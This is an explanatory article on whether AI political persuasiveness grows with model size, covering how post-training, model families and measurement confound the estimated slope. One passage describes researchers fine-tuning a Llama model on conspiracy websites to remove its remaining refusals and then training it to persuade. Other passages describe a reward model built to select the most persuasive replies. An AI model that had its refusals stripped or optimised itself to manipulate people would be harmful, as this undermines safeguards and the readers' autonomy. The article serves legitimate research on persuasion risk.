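# Confounds in estimating how AI persuasiveness scales with model size

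## How persuasiveness is measured and plotted against model size

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce political arguments that change people's minds. To measure this effect, researchers have people read a model's text or converse with the model, then compare their opinions with those of a control group that wasn't exposed to persuasion. The difference between the two groups' average opinions is the model's persuasive effect, in percentage points (pp) on an agreement scale from 0 to 100. Researchers can then plot this effect against size for many models and fit a line or curve, called a scaling curve, through the points. Its slope is the increase in persuasive effect associated with multiplying model size by a given factor, usually ten.

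Researchers commonly measure a model's size by its parameter count or its training compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count ranges from tens of millions to hundreds of billions or more. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a developer adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well. All later training, including fine-tuning on example conversations, is called post-training, and it turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions.

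Interest in these curves comes from pre-training, where error at predicting text generally falls as models grow. Performance on a particular task need not improve in the same way. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) point out that scores on some tasks level off with size, while on others they fall, or fall and then recover. No automatic test can reliably score persuasion, because it is a change in real people's attitudes, so every point on the curve requires hundreds of participants. Most of the evidence comes from two large projects led by Kobi Hackenburg of the Oxford Internet Institute, one on single written messages and one on conversations.

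### Random assignment and the control group

For the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each person one of ten policy proposals, such as abolishing the electoral college or adding restrictions at the border. They took the proposals from an earlier study in which messages had measurably changed opinion, and in which the average views of both Democrats and Republicans were moderate enough to leave room for change.

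A second random draw determined what each participant read. 75% of participants read a message from a language model, 5% read one written by a human, and 20%, the control group, read nothing. All participants then answered four questions about the proposal on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose average support for a proposal is 50 in the control group and 56 among people who read a message about it. The message's estimated persuasive effect is then 6 percentage points. Under random assignment, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a chance difference to expect. If people had chosen what to read, those who read the message might already have favoured the proposal more, and the 6 points would partly reflect that earlier support.

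This protection weakens if people drop out for reasons connected with what they read. Only 188 participants, about 0.5%, left after passing the attention check. The highest rate in any group was 2.17%, or eight people, among those who read the smallest model's messages. The sample leaned liberal, Democratic and female, but Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an unusually persuadable sample would raise all the effects together without changing the shape of the curve. That is plausible if the extra persuadability is about the same for good and bad messages.

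The messages came from 24 models. Twenty-two were open-weight, meaning their developers had published the parameters, and ranged from 70 million parameters (Pythia-70M) to 72 billion (Qwen1.5-72B). They belonged to five families, each a set of models that one developer released in several sizes, usually with similar architecture and training text. The researchers started from the pre-trained versions and gave all 22 the same brief post-training on 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. The other two models, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial systems at the time and came with their developers' own post-training. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of the ten proposals, for a total of 720.

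The researchers assigned readers in the AI group to four model size classes with equal probability. The smallest class had fourteen models and the two largest classes had two each, so each of the smallest models would be expected to have about 350 readers and each of the four largest about 2,400.

### From raw answers to a slope

The main analysis had two steps, and Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered both by filing a public plan before seeing the results. First, they used a regression to estimate each message's persuasive effect, comparing people who read the message with the control group and adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge. Random assignment already balances these traits on average, but adjusting for them makes the estimates more precise by removing some of the variation between people that has nothing to do with the message.

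In the second step they regressed the message effects on the natural logarithm of the parameter count. This is a meta-regression, a regression whose data points are themselves estimates. It gives more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

AI messages on the same issue shared a control group, so the errors in their estimated effects were correlated. If the control group for the foreign aid proposal happened to be unusually hostile to foreign aid, all 72 AI messages on that subject would look more persuasive than they were. Treating them as 72 independent pieces of evidence would understate the uncertainty, so the researchers included both the sizes of the errors and the correlations between them in the regression.

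The regression also allows for real differences in persuasiveness that model size does not explain. It estimates a standard deviation of 3.42 pp between messages from the same model on the same proposal, 2.32 pp between proposals, some of which are easier to argue for than others, and 0.98 pp between models of the same size. Persuasiveness therefore varied more with the particular message and the proposal than with the choice among models of the same size. The slope also varied between proposals, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

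The two main estimates are an average persuasive effect of 5.77 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48) and a slope of 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count (0.65 to 1.87). One unit is about a 2.72-fold increase in parameters. The same slope is 2.9 points per tenfold increase (1.5 to 4.3), and doubling the parameters is associated with a gain of about 0.9 points.

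Hackenburg and colleagues attach the average effect, 5.77 pp, to a model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters. That size is the plain mean of the 24 parameter counts, with an assumed 300 billion for each of the two commercial models, whose real sizes are secret. The mean of the logarithms corresponds to a much smaller model, of about 6 billion parameters. If the researchers centred the logarithm on its own mean, as is usual, the 5.77 pp belongs to that smaller model, and the fitted line is near 8 pp at 37.9 billion. The slope is the same in either case.

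### A straight line on a logarithmic axis

Researchers favour a logarithmic axis for plotting persuasiveness against model size because the sizes span several powers of ten. Equal distances on this axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 to 100 billion. On an ordinary axis ending at 300 billion, 22 of the 24 models in the single-message experiment would fall in the left quarter.

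The choice of axis greatly changes how the result looks. For example, a hypothetical set of models could have a persuasive effect of 2 percentage points at 1 billion parameters that rises by 3 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, close to the slope Hackenburg and colleagues found.

| Parameters (billions) | Persuasive effect (pp) | Gain over the previous row (pp) | Gain per added billion (pp) |
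|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | – |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 8 | 3 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 3 | 0.0033 |

On a logarithmic axis, the four points are evenly spaced and lie on a straight line. On an ordinary axis, they rise steeply at first and then flatten, because the second gain of 3 pp takes ten times as many added parameters as the first, and the third takes ten times as many again. The persuasive effect is *a* + *b* log(size), and its rate of increase per added parameter is proportional to *b* divided by size. A logarithmic curve therefore has diminishing returns, but its slope never reaches zero and it has no ceiling. In this example, ten thousand billion parameters would give 14 pp, and the predicted effect would keep rising with size until it reached the limit of the 0–100 scale.

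Hackenburg and colleagues plotted their fit both ways, in two panels. They concluded that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were "only slightly more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. "Slightly" is a judgement, since the fitted line puts a tenfold difference in parameters at 2.9 pp, half of the average effect of 5.77 pp. They also based the phrase on direct comparisons, in which models as small as Qwen1.5-7B were about as persuasive as the two commercial models. The fitted line predicts a gap of 4.7 pp between 7 billion and 300 billion parameters, so the results of those comparisons depend as much on how far particular models fall above or below the line as on its slope.

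### From the preprint to the journal article

The single-message results first circulated in June 2024 as a preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. PNAS published the revised article in March 2025. Both versions use the same data and report the same numbers in the main results table, including the 5.77, the 1.26 and the standard deviations.

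The revision softened the claims based on those numbers. In the title, "log scaling law" became "diminishing returns", which could describe several different curves. The preprint's abstract predicted that larger models "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of messages, while the article says they "may not significantly increase" it. The preprint also announced an "imminent ceiling" on the returns to size, while the article mostly refers to an "effective ceiling" that models may soon reach. A logarithm has no ceiling, so the fitted line alone did not support the preprint's stronger claim. That claim also depended on the finding that the largest models already scored full marks for coherent, on-topic writing, which the article states more cautiously too.

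New analyses prompted the change of title. The preprint had tested the straight line only by adding squared and cubed terms, and neither improved the fit. For the article, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried four other formulas for diminishing returns, and an S-shaped one fitted somewhat better than the logarithm. The preregistered plan had not included these comparisons, so they were exploratory. The researchers also repeated the main analysis without Pythia-70M, whose messages readers identified as machine-written unusually often, and the result held. It had already held when they assumed sizes of a trillion parameters and more for the two commercial models.

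### Conversations in three British studies

The second project replaced the single message with a live conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three studies with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, and published them in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The studies had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part in more than one, so the number of different individuals was 42,357.

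Each participant first rated a policy from 0 to 100 on three questions and explained the rating in writing. One policy was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. The participant then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a given position. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, the participant answered the same three questions.

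Most of the control group also talked to a model, but about harmless topics such as dogs, cats or working from home. In the first study, a fifth of the control group read a non-political text instead. This is a closer comparison than in the single-message experiment, where control participants read nothing. Both the control chats and the political chats take time and involve a machine, so the difference between the groups better isolates the effect of political persuasion. The researchers also asked for people's opinions beforehand and adjusted for their answers, which makes every estimate more precise.

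The three studies tested 19 models, some with extra training to make them more persuasive. The scaling analysis uses 17 models without that training. The researchers post-trained ten of these with the same procedure and used the other seven as their developers had released them. Several models appeared in more than one study, so the curve is fitted to 22 estimated effects. The horizontal axis shows training compute rather than parameter count, from 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs for Qwen1.5-0.5B to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3.

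In each study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated every model's persuasive effect against the control group. They then pooled the studies in a meta-regression on the base-10 logarithm of compute, so one unit is a tenfold increase in compute. Each study had its own intercept. The first study covered ten issues and the later two drew on 697, so with a shared intercept, differences in the issues or participants could have been mistaken for an effect of model size.

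The preregistered pooled slope is 1.59 percentage points per tenfold increase in training compute. Given the statistical model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the slope lies between 1.07 and 2.13 (a Bayesian credible interval). The slope was similar, at 1.83 percentage points, among models the researchers post-trained themselves, but there was no reliable slope among models post-trained by their developers.

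Dropout was more common than in the single-message experiment. In the first study, 3.5% of participants left between assignment and the final questions, and the rate differed somewhat between conditions. To check whether this affected the slope, Hackenburg and colleagues re-estimated it assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and it changed from 1.59 to 1.58. Weighting the sample to match the British census for age, sex and education also made no substantial difference.

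The published coefficients give the line for the first study as 1.39 + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute), with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOPs. For the third study, the line is 0.94 percentage points higher. The table compares the line with the measured effects for eight of the 22 estimates.

| Model | Study | Training compute (FLOPs) | Measured effect (pp) | Fitted line (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1 | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 | 2.8 |
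| Qwen1.5-7B | 1 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1 | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | about 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 | 11.3 |

The line fits well over most of the range. The large misses are at the top, where the March 2025 version of GPT-4o is more than 2 percentage points above the line and Grok-3 is more than 2 points below it. Developers do not publish how much compute they used to train such models, so the last four values on the horizontal axis are third-party estimates.

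As with the earlier project, the wording changed between versions but the slope did not. The July 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same slope of 1.59. Its abstract traces AI's persuasive power more to post-training and prompting than to size or personalization, and presents this as contrary to popular concerns. The accepted version keeps the comparison but omits the remark about popular concerns. It adds that size and personalization "had smaller effects", which makes explicit that size had some effect, as a slope clearly above zero implies.

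### Two headlines for one kind of curve

Both teams fitted a straight line to persuasiveness against the logarithm of model size, and both found a slope reliably above zero. On such a line, each doubling of size adds the same amount of persuasiveness, so each additional parameter or operation adds less than the one before. The phrase "diminishing returns" in the first project's title describes this shrinking gain. The caption of the second project's main figure, "Persuasiveness of conversational AI increases with model scale", describes the steady gain per doubling, so the two descriptions are compatible.

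The two slopes are hard to compare. The first is 2.9 pp for ten times the parameters and the second is 1.59 pp for ten times the compute, and a model with ten times the parameters usually takes more than ten times the compute to train. The projects also differed in country, issues, models and control groups. In the second project, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasiveness could increase more with model size in conversation than in single messages, but the published slopes are not enough to establish this. Two of the conversation studies also tested single messages, one from GPT-4o and the other from GPT-4.5. Conversation was more persuasive by about 3 pp or more, but both models are at the top of the size range, so this comparison does not measure how the persuasiveness of single messages changes with size.

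### What random assignment leaves open

Both projects randomly assigned participants to models, but developers had already chosen each model's size, along with many details of its training text, architecture and post-training. The persuasive effect of a single model is therefore an experimental result, while the slope across models is a correlation. Anything that varies with size and also affects persuasion is a confound, and the fitted slope includes its effect. Comparing models within one family removes some of this confounding, because they share much of their design. Hackenburg and colleagues added a separate term for each family to the single-message regression, and the association with size remained. Models in the same family can still differ in more than size. In the conversation studies, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 was trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words)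 and the four-billion-parameter one on 2.4 trillion.

Post-training can confound the slope of persuasiveness against model size because it differs between developers and can change persuasiveness more than a tenfold change in size does. Very small models may fail to write a coherent argument at all, and differences in prompts and text length can also affect the slope. The measure of size matters too. Llama 3.1 8B has fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B but took about twice the compute to train, so their order depends on which measure is plotted. Some researchers plot persuasiveness against release date or a general capability score instead, so the slope includes the effects of everything else that improved over the same period. Each model's persuasive effect is a noisy estimate, and a study may have too few models, issues or participants to detect a slope that exists. A straight line on a logarithmic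 axis is also an assumption, and the true curve may bend or level off where the data are thin.

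## Post-training that differs from model to model

Larger models usually have newer post-training too, and post-training affects how willingly and how well a model argues a case. The resulting error in the estimated slope of persuasiveness against model size is called omitted-variable bias, and its magnitude can be calculated with a short formula.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose that a model's persuasive effect depends on its size and on its post-training:

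persuasive effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(size) + *c* × *P* + chance error

Here *P* is a measure of the post-training a model has had, and *c* is the number of percentage points that one unit of it adds. The true slope is *b*, the gain from a tenfold increase in size when post-training stays the same. Researchers usually can't observe *P*, so they fit a line to size alone. Apart from chance error, the slope of that line is

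estimated slope = *b* + *c* × *g*

where *g* is the average change in *P* that goes with a tenfold increase in size. The bias is therefore zero if post-training has no effect on persuasion, and also if it has an effect but doesn't vary systematically with size. In the latter case it only adds scatter around the line. With a handful of models, though, *g* can be far from zero by chance.

Suppose two models differ by a factor of ten in training compute, and the true slope is 1.6 pp per tenfold increase, about the same as the pooled estimate from the conversation studies. With identical post-training, the larger model is ahead by 1.6 pp. If its post-training adds 3.5 pp more than the smaller model's does, the estimated slope is 5.1 pp. If the smaller model has the 3.5 pp advantage instead, the estimate is −1.9 pp, and size appears to make models less persuasive. Recruiting more participants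 would not help, because the slope would be wrong even if both models' persuasive effects were measured perfectly.

A wider range of sizes helps. If the same two models differed in size by a factor of 10,000, the 3.5 pp would be spread over four tenfold steps, and the estimate would be about 2.5 or 0.7 pp per step.

### Chat-tuned models and models as released

Hackenburg and colleagues could look for this bias in their conversation studies because they had post-trained ten of the 17 models themselves. The slope is 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute (95% credible interval 1.42 to 2.25) among these chat-tuned models, and 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) among the models that developers had post-trained.

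In a joint regression on all the models, the second slope is 1.39 pp lower than the first (−2.72 to −0.11 for the difference). Hackenburg and colleagues reported −1.41 (−2.76 to −0.13) in the preprint. The joint regression applies one set of adjustments for the three studies to every model, so the difference is not exactly 0.32 minus 1.83.

If the true slope is 1.83 in both groups, the formula implies that *c* × *g* is about −1.5 among the developers' models, meaning that their post-training would have to add 1.5 pp less with each tenfold increase in compute. These models span about two and a half orders of magnitude in compute, from Qwen1.5-72B-chat to Grok-3, so post-training would have to add nearly 4 pp less at the top of the range than at the bottom.

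The researchers tested two versions of Qwen1.5-72B that share the same pre-training. The version they chat-tuned themselves had a persuasive effect of 6.26 percentage points, and the developer's chat version had an effect of 8.68 points. The difference is 2.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 4.0 if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

The evidence weakly favours post-training as at least part of the reason the developers' line is flatter. The line could also be flatter because size matters less at the top, since GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are larger than any chat-tuned model. But that would have flattened both groups, and they already differ where their sizes overlap, between about 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Over this range the chat-tuned models rise from 6.3 pp to between 8.1 and 8.7 pp. The developers' models start at 8.7 and 7.7 pp for the two Qwen chat models,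 and at the other end of the range the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored between 8.4 and 8.6 pp in all three studies. Most of these estimates have standard errors of about half a point, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The evidence that the slopes differ is weaker than it looks from the two headline numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered the separate analyses, and the interval for the difference almost reaches zero. The developers' slope is estimated from few models over a short range, so its interval is wide enough that it just includes 1.83. The conversation studies therefore show quite clearly that persuasiveness rises with size when post-training is the same, but leave open whether it rises among models as released.

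### Two versions of GPT-4o

In their third study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o and assigned both the same estimated pre-training compute. The March release had a persuasive effect of 11.76 pp, compared with 8.62 pp for the August release. The March release also made more factual claims per conversation when prompted to use information.

The researchers estimated the difference between the two at 3.50 pp. Their pooled line predicts a gain of 1.59 pp for ten times the compute and 3.19 pp for a hundred times, so they concluded that an update to post-training had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in compute would. However, the 3.50 pp includes conditions in which a second model helped to choose the replies, and the line was fitted without such conditions. The matching comparison gives 3.15 pp (2.32 to 3.99), so the update had about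 the same effect as a hundredfold increase, not a clearly larger one. That is still a very large effect for a change that does not move a model along the horizontal axis.

The comparison also assumes that the two versions are equal in scale, though Hackenburg and colleagues describe them only as "thought to be equivalent in scale". If the March version had more pre-training, part of the difference is due to scale.

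The two versions of GPT-4o provide a real case of the worked example. GPT-4.5, with an estimated 5.5 times the compute of GPT-4o, had a persuasive effect of 10.51 pp in the same study. A line drawn to GPT-4.5 from the August version of GPT-4o rises by 2.5 pp per tenfold increase in compute, while one drawn from the March version falls by 1.7 pp. The sign of the slope therefore depends on which release of GPT-4o the researcher happened to test.

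### Training a model to persuade

Companies rarely disclose how they train their commercial models, so researchers can't tell from comparing releases which part of post-training made the difference. In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues themselves added two kinds of training, separately and together, to chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B.

The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers predicted each participant's final opinion in the first study from their starting opinion and personal characteristics, then kept the quarter of conversations in which opinion had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They trained the models on 9,270 of these conversations.

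The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuaded a participant would be at the end. At every turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues count this as post-training, although it does not change the persuading model's parameters.

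The reward model raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 pp (1.89 to 2.75). Supervised fine-tuning raised it by 0.26 pp (−0.17 to 0.69), which is not statistically significant. Neither appeared to change the effect of the other.

The results for individual models are more direct evidence about the slope. Llama 3.1 405B took about 50 times as much compute to train as the 8B model, or 1.7 orders of magnitude more, so each row of the table gives a slope between the two models.

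| Post-training | Llama 3.1 8B (pp) | Llama 3.1 405B (pp) | Slope (pp per tenfold compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuning only | 5.93 | 7.64 | 1.0 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 6.72 | 7.81 | 0.6 |
| With the reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 | 0.5 |
| With both | 9.07 | 9.93 | 0.5 |

Both models in each row had the same training, but the slope with the reward model is half the slope without it. The formula can't account for this because it assumes that post-training adds the same amount at every size. If a procedure helps small models more, the slope depends on the procedure, so there is no single true slope to recover.

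The reward model added 3.0 pp to the small model and 2.1 pp to the large one. The difference between these gains could be chance, since its standard error is about 0.7 pp by a rough calculation from the group sizes. But the gain was also smaller in the commercial models, where choosing replies with a reward model added 0.63 pp on average (0.21 to 1.05). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

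The reward model also makes model size harder to measure, because it is a version of GPT-4o. A small Llama model that uses it depends on a much larger model at every turn, so plotting the pair at 8 billion parameters understates the size of the system that did the persuading.

### Successive stages of training at one size

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) held model size fixed and varied only the training. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that another developer had modified to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages.

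1. Supervised fine-tuning on web pages that promote conspiracy theories. The modified model still refused an instruction to be more persuasive, and this stage, which the researchers call misalignment, removed the remaining refusals.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on pairs of claims and arguments from a persuasion dataset that Anthropic published in 2024.
3. Preference optimization on pairs of arguments for the same claim. The training favours the argument that had shifted readers' ratings more.

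The researchers recruited 857 Americans through Prolific and analysed the 835 who answered every question. They randomly assigned each person to read neutral texts, texts from the model after one of the three stages, or texts from GPT-4. Participants read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, and gave their position before and after each one. Every model tailored its texts to the reader's demographic details, politics and stated values, while the neutral texts were the same for everyone.

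| Text | Participants | Average change in attitude | Change beyond neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 156 | 0.056 | – |
| After conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| After persuasive fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| After preference optimization | 176 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

The changes are in units of the study's agreement scale, so they are not comparable with the percentage points elsewhere. The second stage increased the average change by 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Relative to the neutral text, it more than doubled the model's persuasive effect without adding any parameters. The third stage added 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.81). With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for that gain runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.2, so the third stage probably didn't help as much as the second, but it could have helped half as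 much.

In the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4's average was almost identical to the neutral text's, which is odd because GPT-4-Turbo was among the most persuasive models in the first project's single-message experiment. The researchers also ran a supplementary regression in which the effect could depend on a person's starting opinion, but its estimates are hard to reconcile with the averages. For a person with a median starting opinion, the regression puts GPT-4 0.127 above the neutral text. It also puts preference optimization 0.121 below persuasive fine-tuning, although preference optimization has the slightly higher average. Only the gain from persuasive fine-tuning is nearly the same in both, at 0.075 in the regression and 0.076 in the averages. Because the researchers had not preregistered the study and the data violated several assumptions of their planned analysis, this consistent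 gain is the result to rely on.

That gain contrasts with the negligible effect of supervised fine-tuning in the conversation studies, but the models differed in their earlier training. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned chat models that already followed detailed instructions to persuade, while Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites and so had more to gain from seeing well-made arguments. Dalmiere and colleagues had no group that received persuasive training without the conspiracy stage, so their design can't separate the benefit of persuasive training from the benefit of repairing the effects of the conspiracy training. The effect of a training stage apparently depends on the stages before it, so the single quantity *P* in the formula is a considerable simplification.

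### Tuning every model the same way

In both projects, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to remove the confound by giving the open models identical post-training. For the single-message experiment, they trained every open model for three passes on 10,000 examples from GPT-4 Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. For the conversation studies, they used one pass over 100,000 conversations from Ultrachat, another public dataset. Both times they first removed examples in which the model refused a request or referred to itself as an AI.

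Training all the models on the same amount of the same data sets *g* to zero as far as the procedure goes. It remains uncertain whether the choice of dataset matters, whether the same data affects a small model as much as a large one, and whether anyone uses models like these.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the choice of dataset mattered in a pilot with 2,325 people. They tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples from each of three public datasets (OpenOrca, ShareGPT and GPT-4 Alpaca) and also included Meta's own post-trained version of the model. Each of the four models wrote 30 messages. They found no significant differences, and concluded that the choice of dataset has a limited effect and that 10,000 examples are enough to match Meta's post-training.

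The pilot was too small to support this. If it divided people as the main experiment did, each model had about 440 readers. Opinions on a 0–100 scale might have a standard deviation of about 25 points after adjustment for party and ideology, and messages from the same model also vary in quality. On those assumptions, the pilot had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 pp between two models. The average persuasive effect in the main experiment was only 5.77 pp. The pilot shows that none of the four kinds of post-training was disastrous, but it would probably have missed a difference as small as the 2.4 pp between the two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, and quite possibly the 3 pp between the two versions of GPT-4o.

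The pilot also used only one model size, so it can't show whether a procedure helps small and large models equally. Research on other tasks suggests it might not. On many tasks, models perform at chance until they are capable enough, and *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning shifts this threshold towards weaker models, with the size of the shift depending on the amount of data used. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, fine-tuning on all the available data moved the threshold below every model in the study, while with less data it fell within the range of models studied.

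If writing a persuasive message works in a similar way, 10,000 examples could be enough for a model with 7 billion parameters and too few for one with 70 million. The measured slope would then be steeper than it would be with more thorough tuning. The same data can also fail to bring out a large model's full ability. The chat-tuned Qwen1.5-72B fell well short of the developer's version, and if large models generally lose more than small ones from basic tuning, the measured slope is too shallow. No one has compared thorough and basic tuning across the full range of sizes, so the direction of the net error is unknown.

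### The same problem in benchmark scores

Researchers who compare models on automated tests met this confound earlier and studied it in more detail. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined 56 pre-trained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two well-known tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and fitted

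accuracy = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r*

where *C* is training compute, *c*ₑ is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient *θ* is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

The newer models could have been better designed, or their developers could have trained them on material that resembled the tests. To find out which, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for one test and 600,000 mathematics problems for the other. The newer models' advantage then became small and statistically insignificant, mostly because the older models improved so much. The researchers also compared two groups of older models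 after training only one group on the task. This produced a gap much like the original one, and training both groups further closed it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained the models on the task they were about to test, and found that a fair comparison required a substantial amount of this training. Uniform chat-tuning is similar but less thorough, since GPT-4 Alpaca and Ultrachat teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, not specifically to persuade. The closest equivalent for persuasion is the second row of the Llama table, where both models had learned from successful persuasive conversations. The slope there is 0.6 instead of 1.0, as expected if the smaller model had been further from its potential, but two models are too few to tell.

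They also note that Qwen's developers included instruction data in pre-training, and that Llama 3's developers chose their mixture of pre-training data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Models from these families would have started with an advantage over models trained on plain text, and uniform post-training can't remove that difference.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues published the final version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Later work found that related benchmarks often rank models differently, but agree much more when every model is first trained on the task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets similar agreement using a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. For automated tests, this removes the main practical obstacle to the remedy. Researchers studying persuasion would still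 have to test each retrained model on hundreds of people.

### Comparing models within a family

A correction that takes less work is to give each model family its own intercept (a family fixed effect), as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the single-message regression. The slope then depended only on comparisons between models in the same family, and it remained positive.

The model families contribute very unequally to that result. Pythia has eight sizes, Qwen1.5 six, Yi and Llama-2 three each, and Falcon two. The main figure groups GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as one "frontier" family, and the researchers assumed both were the same size. If the regression also grouped them, the pair contributed nothing to the slope, since two models of equal size can't show an effect of size. The adjusted slope would then come entirely from models of up to 72 billion parameters.

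A similar check is possible for the conversation studies, using the published estimates for the ten chat-tuned models in the first study. Seven are Qwen1.5 models and three are Llama 3.1 models, and the two largest are both Llama, so the effects of family and size are hard to separate. An unweighted line through all ten rises by 2.2 pp per tenfold increase in compute, which is steeper than the published 1.83 because the published analysis gives more weight to the more precise estimates and includes a second study. The unweighted slope is 2.7 within the Qwen family, 2.1 within the Llama family, and 2.5 across all ten models with a separate intercept for each family. Differences between the families therefore don't explain the slope, and may have made it look slightly smaller. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was 2.1 pp less persuasive than Qwen1.5-32B, which has four times as many parameters but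 took almost the same compute to train.

Family fixed effects remove much less of this confound for commercial models, because a developer's post-training changes from one release to the next. The two versions of GPT-4o are in the same family and presumably the same size, but they differ in persuasiveness by about 3 percentage points. A family intercept would absorb their average but not the difference between them. Tuning all models identically addresses this problem directly but is possible only for models whose parameters are public. The most trustworthy slopes come from using both methods to compare chat-tuned models within a family.

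### Commercial models and safety training

The slope among chat-tuned models estimates the effect of size when post-training stays the same. However, very few people talk to a Llama model tuned on 100,000 Ultrachat conversations. They use models as developers release them, so it is also reasonable to ask how persuasiveness changes with size given everything else that developers do to larger models. Post-training is then part of the relationship being estimated rather than a confound. The estimate of 0.32 pp describes this relationship for seven models released by the spring of 2025. It would change if developers divided their efforts differently between small and large models, even if the effect of size itself stayed the same.

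Safety training, for example, could deliberately make the largest models less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this as a limitation of the single-message experiment, in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were the two largest models and the only ones with commercial post-training. If safety training had weakened these models' arguments, the researchers would have underestimated the slope of persuasiveness against model size.

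They thought it unlikely that a developer had trained a model to persuade badly. Persuasion draws on the same skills as creative writing and argument, so such training could make the model worse at much else. A developer worried about political persuasion would more plausibly train the model to refuse, but both models complied with every request.

The reply deals well with deliberate weakening but is less convincing about side effects. A model trained to be balanced and careful about facts may comply with every request for a one-sided message and still write milder messages than it could. Refusals also depend on the wording of the request, and smaller models refuse too. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that another developer had modified to refuse less, and it still refused their persuasion prompt.

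Differences in post-training could bias the slope moderately in either direction. In an unweighted line through the 24 models of the single-message experiment, each percentage point of persuasiveness that safety training took from both commercial models would lower the slope by about 0.17 pp per tenfold increase in parameters. A loss of 3 pp would lower it by about 0.5 pp, compared with an estimate of 2.9 pp. If commercial post-training instead made the two models 2.4 pp more persuasive than uniform tuning would have, as the developer's version of Qwen1.5-72B was, the slope would be about 0.4 pp too steep. To settle this, researchers would need to apply their own tuning to the pre-trained versions of commercial models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not released.

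## Basic competence, prompts and message length

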